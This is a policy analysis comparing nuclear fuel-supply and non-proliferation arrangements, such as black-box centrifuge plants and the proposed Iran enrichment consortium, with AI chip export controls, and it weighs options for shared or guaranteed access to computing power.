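Eurodif and Angarsk protected their technology by keeping the plant in the supplier's country, whereas the black-box method is meant to protect it when the plant is in the customer's country. According to UNIDIR, the term "black box" has no agreed technical definition. It first referred to protecting a supplier's trade secrets, and governments later adopted the method to slow the spread of weapons technology.

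The supplier builds the centrifuges in its own factory, ships them in sealed casings and installs them without local staff present. Local staff may then operate the plant, though under the Saudi plan Americans would do so. Local operators receive only the information they need to run the plant safely and legally. The contract forbids them to rearrange the cascades or change the enrichment level, and a machine may stop working if somebody opens it. Even a person who saw the parts would not know how to manufacture them.

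Russia supplied China with centrifuges on these terms from the 1990s. Urenco and the French company Areva did the same for a plant in New Mexico, though American regulators could see some information for safety and licensing. China and the United States already had nuclear weapons, so neither sale tested whether the method would keep a state from getting a bomb. The proposed Saudi plant would be the first supplied this way to a state without nuclear weapons.

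The method works best against copying, but operators still learn something from years of running a plant. UNIDIR notes that outsiders do not know how much China's own centrifuges are based on the Russian ones. The method would not have stopped Khan, who took his designs from a contractor on the supplier's side.

Black-boxing gives less protection against misuse of the plant, because a host such as Saudi Arabia could seize the sealed machines and use them to enrich uranium further. Ordinary safeguards should detect missing uranium, but the IAEA designed them to track material, not knowledge. UNIDIR therefore recommends the Additional Protocol, or something equivalent, for any black-box plant in a state without nuclear weapons. It also suggests contracts that ban nationalisation and allow the supplier to withdraw maintenance, fuel and the machines, although removing the machines would be difficult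 once the host had decided to keep them.

UNIDIR also thinks that excluding the host from ownership, access and operation could reduce these risks while still meeting the host's wish for sovereignty. That seems optimistic, because the host would have a plant on its territory and some tax revenue, but no more control over its fuel supply than a customer abroad, unless it was prepared to seize the plant.

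### The consortium proposed for Iran

In 2005 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the UN that Iran would accept foreign partners in its enrichment programme. Von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, revived the idea in a 2023 article, using Urenco as their model. It entered the American-Iranian talks in spring 2025. According to Dawn, Iran's foreign ministry denied reports that Iran had proposed it, and the Arms Control Association reported that Washington denied the two sides had discussed a joint venture. On 31 May 2025 the United States included a consortium in a written offer to Iran. The idea had come from Oman, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025).

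*US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes a proposed consortium whose possible members were the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and perhaps Turkey. The consortium would sell reactor fuel to countries in the region under IAEA inspection. While the partners set it up, Iran could keep enriching above ground, at first to no more than 3 per cent, but would have to stop enriching underground. The United States would also help Iran obtain power reactors. Once Iran began to receive these benefits, it would have to stop enriching on its own soil.

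The offer was attractive because both governments could call it a victory. President Trump could say that a group of countries was enriching uranium and Iran was not, while Iran could say that it had never given up enrichment. But the offer left the plant's location unclear. A senior Iranian official said that Iran might consider a consortium on its territory, but that one elsewhere was "certainly doomed to fail" (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). Washington wanted the plant outside Iran. Negotiators also considered an island in the Gulf, though that would still be in some country's territory. Sinaiee (2025), in *Island vibes?*, reports that location had become a central point of contention. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the offer in early June, and Israel attacked Iran about a week later, before another round of talks.

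Both governments had good reasons for their positions on where to put the plant. Nephew and Clawson, two analysts at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, argue that any enrichment plant inside Iran is a possible route to a weapon, whoever runs it, because Iran could seize the machines and might take the foreign staff hostage. They advise counting every centrifuge in a shared plant as if it were Iranian. Iran had already been part-owner of a plant abroad and received no uranium from it. If a partnership fails, the host state can keep the machines, and its partners can only claim compensation.

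Other hosts in the region would also have posed problems. The UAE had promised the United States not to enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia wanted enrichment partly to match Iran, so a plant there would have worried other governments.

The offer also did not specify whose centrifuges the consortium would use. If it used Iran's, the other members might learn about centrifuges from Iran. If it bought better foreign ones for a plant in Iran, Iran might learn from them, which Nephew and Clawson would forbid. UNIDIR's solution is a black-box plant that the supplier owns and runs at first. Staff from the region would later receive supervised training, and in the long term those from states with good safeguards records could take over operations. This would give members a reason to cooperate with inspectors. But the final stage would also give them much of the knowledge that the sealed machines were meant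 to protect, and a state with a good record today could have an unfriendly government in 20 years.

The commercial case was also weak. The UAE's four reactors and Iran's one at Bushehr together need about 525,000 units of enrichment work a year, which existing contracts already supply. Nephew and Clawson conclude that a consortium is mainly a way for both sides to save face. That has some value because the dispute is partly about dignity, but it does not make a plant safe.

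Iran returned to the idea in February 2026, when it offered to pause most enrichment for three to five years and then have a regional consortium handle it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that an Iranian official said Iran would consider joining a consortium if the United States lifted sanctions and recognised Iran's right to peaceful enrichment. Membership would therefore not have ended Iran's claim to a national plant. The American and Israeli attack on 28 February ended the talks.

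In November 2026 Iran was reviewing mediators' new proposals on the future of its nuclear programme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. The officials who described the proposals gave no details, so they may include a consortium. A shared plant abroad that uses Iran's enriched uranium is very unlikely, because Iran refuses to let any of it leave the country.

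## How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Most schemes for sharing nuclear fuel left the centrifuges with the supplier and sold customers the enriched uranium, whereas chip exporters sell the machine. In their appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, but they add in a note that a chip is closer to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On that reading, a country that imports 100,000 advanced chips has bought the equivalent of an enrichment plant, while the UAE buys only fuel for its reactors.

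Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The American security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject non-proliferation as a model for AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while an old AI model is just less capable than newer ones. They describe the IAEA's regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere.

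### Property by property

| Property | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Radioactive; enrichment plants can be small | Large sites visible from space, small ones not | Partly |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled item | 1 to 3 firms at many stages | Yes, and chips are more concentrated |
| Lifetime and value | Reactors consume it; stocks keep for decades | Chips run for years but date quickly | No |
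| Use from a distance | Impossible | Routine | No |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Easy | No |
| Threshold for danger | Physics fixes it | A rough stand-in for capability | Weakly |
| Effect of better methods | Same enrichment work per weapon | Less compute per capability each year | No |
| Verification | Decades of inspections | Some tools, no inspectorate | Partly |
| Legal basis | Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | No |

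Uranium is easier to detect up close than chips are. Detectors at ports can pick up radioactive material, and the IAEA found uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites, but chips leave no radioactive trace. A large data centre is easier to detect from far away than a centrifuge plant because it uses much more power. At roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 240 megawatt-hours, which a 10-megawatt data centre uses in a day.

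Data centres also become hard to find below about that size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can mostly detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their unusually large cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of coolers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

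These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 chips, so they would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels, and that inspectors could check samples of the sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, to remain unaccounted for, which is ten times as many as a large secret project would need.

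The comparison favours chips on number of suppliers. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory, for example, and TSMC still had a near-monopoly on making AI chips in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

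The nuclear figures come from a textbook on safeguards and cover makers of equipment rather than sellers of enriched uranium, so they indicate how many companies a smuggler could approach. Khan's contacts among Urenco's suppliers helped Pakistan to enrich uranium in little more than two years. Similar contacts would not get a country a leading chip factory that quickly. Four years after the first American controls on AI chips, Huawei still produces far less AI compute than Nvidia.

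A reactor uses up its fuel, but low-enriched uranium keeps for decades in storage, so the fuel bank in Kazakhstan can hold it until a customer needs it. Chips run for years without further deliveries, but a stockpile of them soon becomes outdated. The world has about 20 million AI chips, and Epoch AI expects the number to double roughly every nine months, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. At that rate, a country that held 1 per cent of them and could buy no more would hold about 0.06 per cent after three years.

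Unlike enriched uranium, chips can be used remotely, so a company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia. Remote access gave Chinese companies a way around American export controls, but it can also help regulators. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and promoting cloud access, because this keeps chips in a few large data centres that governments can track. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer, as Microsoft did with Nayara. Tracking and cutting off users is easier when they rent compute, which helps regulators but also leads governments to want their own.

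The weights that a training run produces are even easier to transfer than access to the chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel. A stolen weapon design is of little use without the uranium, whereas someone with stolen weights and moderate skill can skip the expensive training. Iran could dilute its 60 per cent uranium while inspectors watched, but Barnett knows of no way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Compute controls therefore have to work before a dangerous model exists.

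Thresholds are much more informative for uranium than for AI. Iran and its negotiating partners argued over the permitted level of enrichment, but everyone could calculate how much work separated each level from a weapon. An AI threshold is a proxy for what the finished model will be able to do, which nobody can measure in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. The limits in those four range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

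A limit on training also misses the capability that developers gain by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Better software and falling limits

Better centrifuges speed up enrichment but do not reduce the amount of it that a weapon requires, whereas the compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a fall of about sixtyfold a year for developers matching a level that others have already reached.

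Small differences in the yearly rate soon have large effects. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, would take 10,000 H100s about 12 days at full speed. The table shows what the same capability would require three years later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Hardware needed after three years |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 1,250 H100s for 12 days |
| Tenfold | 10 H100s for 12 days |
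| Fiftyfold | One H100 for about a day |

At the middle rate, the project would shrink to 1,000 chips within a year, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to supervise more and smaller sites. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics card.

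The evidence for these rates is thin. Epoch AI's article notes that published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and that much of the gain may come from better training data. Some of the gain also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so applying their results to runs of 10²³ means extrapolating 100,000-fold.

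If progress does depend on scale, a cap on compute would also slow the software improvements that weaken the cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them, so capability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing. It also suggests that researchers under a lasting limit might learn to get more out of small runs, which seems likely because academic laboratories already do this to some extent. A cap would probably delay advances in capability by years, but not decades.

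Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require some limits on research. One nuclear precedent, cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is the American doctrine that information about weapon design is "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists. A similar rule for AI would affect universities and companies in every country that agreed to it. A host country would then give up some control over its scientists as well as its chips, whereas the NPT does not require its members to give up control over their scientists.

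### Inspectors and treaties

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) called the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. The bombing of Iran has since ended inspections at its enrichment sites, but the method is still sound, because inspectors can check whether all the uranium that enters a plant is accounted for. A computation leaves no residue to weigh or swab, so inspectors would have to rely on logs, sensors and the chips themselves.

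Ansari finds that the tools available now mainly suit a domestic regulator, and that those a treaty would need most still require research. Ansari also takes a useful standard from the IAEA, that monitoring equipment need not be unbreakable if breaking it leaves evidence. A state laboratory could tamper with a few chips, but tampering with thousands would be impractical. The bigger danger is that a state corrupts the chips' design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run.

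No treaty grants states a right to compute or forbids them to build dangerous AI. Iran can cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Malaysia had no similar provision to cite when Washington extended its licensing rules in November 2026. If a state secretly trained a dangerous model, other governments could not accuse it of breaking a commitment.

The NPT depended on a shared fear. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that American defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American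 dominance. A compute treaty would meet the same suspicion today, since most AI compute is in the United States. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown them what a nuclear weapon could do.

### Which objections survive

The case against the nuclear model is weakest in its claim that suppliers cannot withhold any input to AI. Horowitz and Kahn contrast chips with scarce nuclear materials, but suppliers only delayed Pakistan and Iran, which both learned to enrich uranium. Chip suppliers have so far delayed China at least as effectively. Horowitz and Kahn are right that this lead is temporary and that smugglers have moved Nvidia chips to China. Belfield accepts that the case for controls would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to train large models across scattered sites.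 On Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms and data are already improving quickly enough to be a serious problem for controls.

The point that chips have general uses still holds. Refusing to sell a country chips may harm its hospitals, banks and software companies, whereas refusing to sell it centrifuges does not.

The argument that AI's value rises gradually also holds for most models. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the concept unproven. Barnett worries about an earlier stage, when models can automate AI research and help build dangerous successors. If that stage is close, one training run could matter as much as a state getting enough enriched uranium for its first weapon.

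An AI Frontiers article instead favors building on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That would suit most commercial AI, because companies that want to sell abroad have a reason to meet common standards. It would not help much against a government training a model in secret, which is the case the nuclear approach is meant for.

### Leverage and civilian need

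A chip exporter can refuse to sell the next generation, but the chips it has already delivered keep working. If the UAE's fuel suppliers all stopped deliveries, its reactors would eventually shut down and the country would lose a quarter of its electricity. Its data centres would keep running without new Nvidia chips, but would gradually fall behind those with newer hardware.

The chip agreement Belfield proposes depends on the penalty of falling behind, which is serious for a government that wants to compete. That penalty does much less for safety. If software improves tenfold a year, chips that now need 12 days for a training run could achieve the same result in little more than a day next year. A country cut off from new chips would therefore fall further behind the frontier while getting closer to any fixed level of dangerous capability.

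Civilian needs also differ. Nuclear power does not require national enrichment, so the UAE could renounce enrichment and still run four reactors. Civilian AI needs large amounts of compute all the time, because every answer a model gives uses some. A country can rent that compute abroad, but then a foreign operator can see its customers and cut them off. The chips that serve the public can also train models, so the closest equivalent to the Emirati promise would be to give up large training runs while keeping the chips.

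### Lessons that carry over

- Suppliers can meet a civilian need without handing over the sensitive equipment, as they do with reactor fuel. Renting out compute is the nearest equivalent.
- Customers remember broken promises. The American fuel cut-offs of the 1970s and the withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 both strengthened the case for national plants.
- Inspectors need access to undeclared sites, because that is where states have hidden weapons work.
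- A state that accepts limits early needs protection in case its neighbours get better terms, as the UAE obtained in 2009.

### Lessons that do not

- A numerical limit cannot stand for 15 years, as the 3.67 per cent limit on Iran's enrichment was meant to.
- A reserve cannot sit in a warehouse until somebody needs it, because the chips would be out of date.
- Nobody can dilute a dangerous model or ship it abroad and be sure that no copy remains.
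- Cutting off supplies does not shut down equipment that the customer already has.

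## Shared and guaranteed computing power: the proposed compromises

Four kinds of arrangement could give states more secure access to compute while still letting outsiders see some of what it is used for. States that lose access could draw on a reserve of compute. Several states could own a cluster or an AI laboratory together. A foreign company could run a data centre and guarantee part of its capacity to local users. Or a state could own its chips and accept registration and inspections in return.

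The nuclear schemes succeeded or failed largely on six questions, which the table applies to compute.

| | Reserve | Joint laboratory | Foreign-run data centre with local access | National chips under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a political cut-off? | Rented compute, if Washington consents in advance; not models | Models; not new chips | No | Installed chips keep running; new ones depend on suppliers |
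| Who decides on release? | An official applying published rules | The members, or Washington in an American-led project | The operator and its home government | The owner for use, suppliers for new chips |
| What does the recipient give up? | A fee, and privacy about emergency use | Money, staff and sole control | Control of operation | Secrecy about its chips and largest training runs |
| Can outsiders verify use? | Yes, through the operator | Members can; others only by invitation | The operator's home government can | Partly |
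| Is it cheaper than a national programme? | Only if several states share it | Yes, for each member | Yes | No |
| Would it satisfy a state that wants the capability? | No | Partly | No | Mostly |

### A reserve for emergencies

None of the main proposals for sharing compute includes a reserve like the IAEA's fuel bank. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closest. It suggests that rich countries could offer poorer ones "dedicated inference capacity", meaning chips set aside to run finished models for them, but does not explain how this would work.

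Uranium can be stored for later use, but unused computing time is lost, and chips in a warehouse quickly become outdated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that "AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled." A compute reserve therefore has to be either working machines kept idle or a right to priority on machines that other customers are using.

A state that normally rents 50,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.3 per cent of the world's stock, would need 219 million chip-hours for six months' cover. At roughly $2.40 an hour, that would cost about $520 million. Prices vary, but this one is based on an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. If the data centre holds as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI's site in Abilene, it has about 50,000 GB200s, or 115,000 H100-equivalents, and supplies about 84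 million H100-hours a month. At the average lowest bid in India's programme, about $1.24 an hour, six months' cover would cost $270 million, but India's pool includes slower chips.

These sums pay for compute the state uses, and keeping compute in reserve would cost more. Renting 50,000 H100-equivalents and leaving them idle would cost about $1 billion a year. Building the same capacity would cost about €1.2 billion, judging by the EU's plans for gigafactories, and the owner would have to replace the chips every few years. A state that paid for its own idle reserve would in effect be buying a second national cluster, and would do better to use it. By comparison, the IAEA's fuel bank raised $150 million, enough for about 20 years.

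A prior claim would be cheaper. Cloud companies would rent the reserved chips to ordinary customers, who would pay less because they might have to give them up at short notice. At an illustrative discount of 20 per cent, the claim would cost about $210 million a year, and the state would also pay the normal price for any compute it used. Five states sharing one claim would pay about $42 million each. When the emergency ended, the chips would go back to their usual customers, whereas a fuel bank has to buy uranium to replace what it supplies.

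A state could also insure only its essential services. If hospitals, tax offices and power grids accounted for a fifth of its compute, six months' cover would require 44 million chip-hours, worth about $105 million. Sharing a claim saves money only if the members do not all need it at the same time. If the United States had a dispute with all five members at once, each would get a fifth of the cover it expected.

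American law is a harder problem than cost. It can probably reach the operators of more than three quarters of the world's AI compute, and BIS can attach conditions to the chips that other operators buy. Washington could therefore stop most operators from honouring a country's claim on the reserve in the same dispute that led the country to make it. The IAEA's staff avoided this problem by refusing uranium whose use suppliers could veto, but nobody can buy leading chips without American conditions. The United States would have to promise in advance not to interfere, as Russia did for its uranium reserve at Angarsk. Without that promise, a reserve might still help in a case like Nayara's, where Washington had imposed no sanctions.

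A reserve of chips would not replace lost models, such as the two that Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw in June 2026. A state relying on a reserve would also need open-weight models that it had already tested, and copies of its data and software stored outside the company that might cut it off.

The release rules could follow the IAEA's, with one official applying published conditions and reporting to a board. They would also have to limit how the recipient used the chips, because 50,000 H100s at full speed would reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in just over two days. Grouping the chips in small sets, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would prevent that. The operator could check that the limit held, so a reserve would be fairly easy to reconcile with safety oversight.

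### A jointly owned laboratory

Training a frontier model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users, so countries can save money by training one together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) uses this argument to propose a joint laboratory for "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some compute but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

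They argue that such countries must now choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, worsen the terms or cut them off. If they hold back, they fall behind economically and militarily. Backing a national company is expensive and still leaves them behind the frontier. Open-weight models cost little, but the authors expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing them as the models become more dangerous.

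The laboratory would have a few core sites. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and could receive access and licences in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would run it under the governments' supervision. The proposal lets the founding members decide whether to license the models, serve them from a central body or publish them. It does not settle who could refuse a member access, a question that Urenco and Eurodif answered in opposite ways. Iran's complaints show how much the answer matters.

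Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion. Ten equal partners would each pay about $2 billion for the cluster. These projections may be too low. At the same growth rate, the leading cluster would cost about $74 billion in 2030, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects $200 billion. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partners need not match American spending, because they could bet on better algorithms and on reliability, which industries such as medicine and finance will pay for.

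The compute is less certain than the blueprint assumed. The plan relied on five EU gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the EU has not yet chosen any sites, and the first may not open until 2028. In October 2025, known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. Members could train a model across several sites, but in an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way.

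If an American company withdrew a model, the laboratory's members would still have their own, but they would not be protected if Washington stopped selling chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that they assume continued access to American hardware. Members would have some leverage if they included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies the chip industry depends on. Belfield doubts that the East Asian governments would use this leverage, because they rely on the United States for defence against China.

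The main safety worry is that the laboratory would add another competitor to a race that many researchers want to slow. Its supporters reply that it would not have to chase profit or market share, and that it could attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private companies. Both points are plausible. But the supporters also expect the laboratory to strengthen its members' armed forces, and they propose no outside inspection, so other states would have to take its commitment to responsible development on trust.

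Belfield proposes a joint project with the United States in charge. The American government, its allies and the leading AI companies would build a cluster on American soil, protected by American security agencies. The model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and received access according to their contributions. Washington would probably make the final decisions after consulting the others, because voting could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted.

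The project would begin with one cluster and one model, and the partners would decide at each stage whether to pay for larger ones. They could use the models over a network, or licensed bodies in each country could receive the weights. Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check whether licensees were copying the weights or changing them in dangerous ways. The largest private training runs would eventually move into the project, because it would have priority for new chips.

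This would make safety oversight easier than the blueprint would. It would be hard to hide a large training run from several governments, and the project could reassure China by sharing edited risk assessments. But the project might reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to one, a concentration of power that Belfield thinks would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

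Allies have good reason to be wary of the terms. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States shut them out after the war. Belfield answers that partners could agree the terms before joining and could always withdraw. But a partner that withdrew would leave its money in an American data centre, much as Iran's money stayed in Eurodif.

People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states share particle accelerators that none could easily afford alone. CERN built its machines one at a time, so members could judge each before paying for the next. An AI laboratory could do the same. CERN's openness to rival states would be harder to copy. CERN could include them because its research has little military use, but Belfield thinks a frontier AI project with China would carry too great a risk of espionage.

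In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a plan of this kind worth €100 billion over five to seven years. The EU has firmly committed about a hundredth of that to its gigafactories, which private consortia will own. No government is publicly known to have committed money to the blueprint or to Belfield's partnership.

### Foreign-run data centres with local access

Arrangements that keep American companies in control have advanced much further. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer complete AI systems for sale abroad. Each package must include hardware, data services, models, security and applications. An American company must lead the group, American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and companies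 from countries of concern, such as China, cannot take part. The models must be majority American-owned or be open-weight models that an American-owned company installs and supports.

In special cases, the Commerce Department can make an exception and let a foreign "national champion" supply most of the hardware and cloud services, or the models, but only in a package for its own country. A French cloud company might therefore run an American-approved system in France but could not sell the same package to Italy.

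The International Trade Administration received 78 applications. On 16 November the department approved the first 33 packages (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the administration now prefers. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the sellers get faster licence reviews and help finding federal finance. A second phase, for single deals that need not include all five layers, opened for applications on 30 November.

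The programme makes buying more convenient but does not protect buyers against a cut-off. Approval does not guarantee a licence, and the application rules do not require sellers to promise that service will continue during a political dispute. On the day the department named the packages, it released the rule requiring licences for chips going to five more countries. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) identifies a separate problem, that the government risks approving deals companies would have made anyway. Salesforce's package supports this point, since it runs on the company's existing cloud and Salesforce already works with governments in more than 30 countries.

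Washington has also kept making deals with individual countries. In November it agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Like the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, this gives one government access on terms its neighbours cannot claim.

The broader American framework is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the AI supply chain with friendly countries. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, 2026). In August the department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Pax Silica deals mainly with supply, so it does not give members a share of anyone's compute.

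Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step but want more than a "buy America" policy. Their compute coalition would be a loose network of democracies without a treaty or a headquarters. Members would speed up approval of one another's data centre investments, adopt common rules for reporting incidents, and do safety research together. Some of this could happen quickly, because each government would mostly change its own rules. They also suggest giving members preferential access to chips, as the Diffusion Rule did, but on terms negotiated with allies instead of imposed on them. In return, members would follow shared standards, for example on data centre security.

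A coalition of this kind would help safety regulators more than separate deals do, because several governments would see incident reports that now go to one or none. Washington could still cut off a member, however. Chatham House warns that, because American policy has been so changeable, allies should be careful about "outsourcing security guarantees to an AI stack they do not control". It recommends spreading infrastructure across like-minded states.

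Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that the worry is understandable but consider American technology and capital indispensable. They also think hosting data centres gives a country leverage. A company that has spent billions on a site has to listen to the host government, and a group of hosts with even a few per cent of the world's compute could do real damage by threatening to take it offline. This argument holds for the UAE, or for several European countries acting together, but not for a country with one modest data centre. It also relies on a threat that would harm the host's own customers first.

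The operator could give a better guarantee in the contract by promising local users a fixed share of capacity and several months' notice before any suspension, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. It could also promise to store the weights of one capable model in the host country for use if service stopped. This promise would be the most valuable to the host and the hardest to get.

Some governments may not need a data centre. CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington help other countries build and use valuable AI applications, so that fewer of them would want frontier compute of their own. This would suit a government that mainly wants better schools or tax collection, but it would not help one that fears losing access to those applications.

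### National chips under inspection

O'Keefe's essay proposes an early version of the fourth arrangement, in which a state owns its chips and accepts oversight in return. Its title recalls Eisenhower's 1953 speech "Atoms for Peace". Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss them, and stopping non-members from undercutting either effort, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. Belfield's chip agreement, published two months later, sets out a similar bargain in more detail.

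O'Keefe does not expect states to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, so members would agree on common standards and write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as governments already do in the international body that fights money laundering. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, its supply of advanced chips and models.

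This is the only one of the four arrangements that gives a state its own machines under its own operators, so it comes closest to satisfying a government that wants the capability itself. It also costs the most, because the state pays for a full national programme, about €1.2 billion for 50,000 H100-equivalents, and then for registration, checks and inspections. Outsiders can verify the chips' location much more reliably than what the chips compute.

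O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a state defect while keeping the compute and model weights it had received. Cutting it off from new chips would punish it only slowly. To prevent this, someone else would have to hold the chips or the weights, and the state would not get the control it joined for. Remote disabling would also protect suppliers, but it would likewise reduce the owner's control. A more acceptable compromise is to deliver chips in instalments, each after an inspection, so that a state that left early would have only part of its allocation.

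The powerful members are the other problem. O'Keefe thinks the scheme works best if private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, but admits that governments may go easy on companies they consider vital to national security. The United States, which has the most compute, would have the most to declare and could most easily refuse inspectors. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the stronger members, at least over export controls. Without similar procedures for inspections, importing states could complain, as Brazil does about the NPT, that the great powers are not keeping their side of the bargain.

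Nobody has set up such an agreement. Washington's approvals for G42 and Humain come closest, but those companies report only to the United States.

### Which arrangement suits which state

A shared claim on foreign computing capacity would most help a small country that rents most of its compute and does not aim to train frontier models, particularly if the claim covered only essential services. The country would need partners in different regions, so that one dispute was unlikely to affect all of them, and a promise from the United States not to block the release of that capacity. Before it has either, it can keep tested open-weight models and spare copies of its data.

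Countries with strong researchers and moderate budgets, such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are well suited to a joint laboratory. They trust one another enough to share secrets, and Urenco shows that such allies can run a sensitive business together for decades. They would have to accept unequal shares and a site in another country. The project makes sense for them even if it never catches up with the leading developers, because it would leave them with trained staff and models that no foreign company could withdraw. Governments that would rather pay for influence in Washington could choose Belfield's version if the United States offered it.

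Foreign-run data centres suit a government that wants construction work, tax revenue and good AI services soon. Malaysia fits this description, and American operators can already get chips there more easily than local ones can. The Malaysian government could use its power over land and electricity to obtain reserved capacity for local firms and a notice period before any suspension. It should not rely on foreign-run data centres for its armed forces or police.

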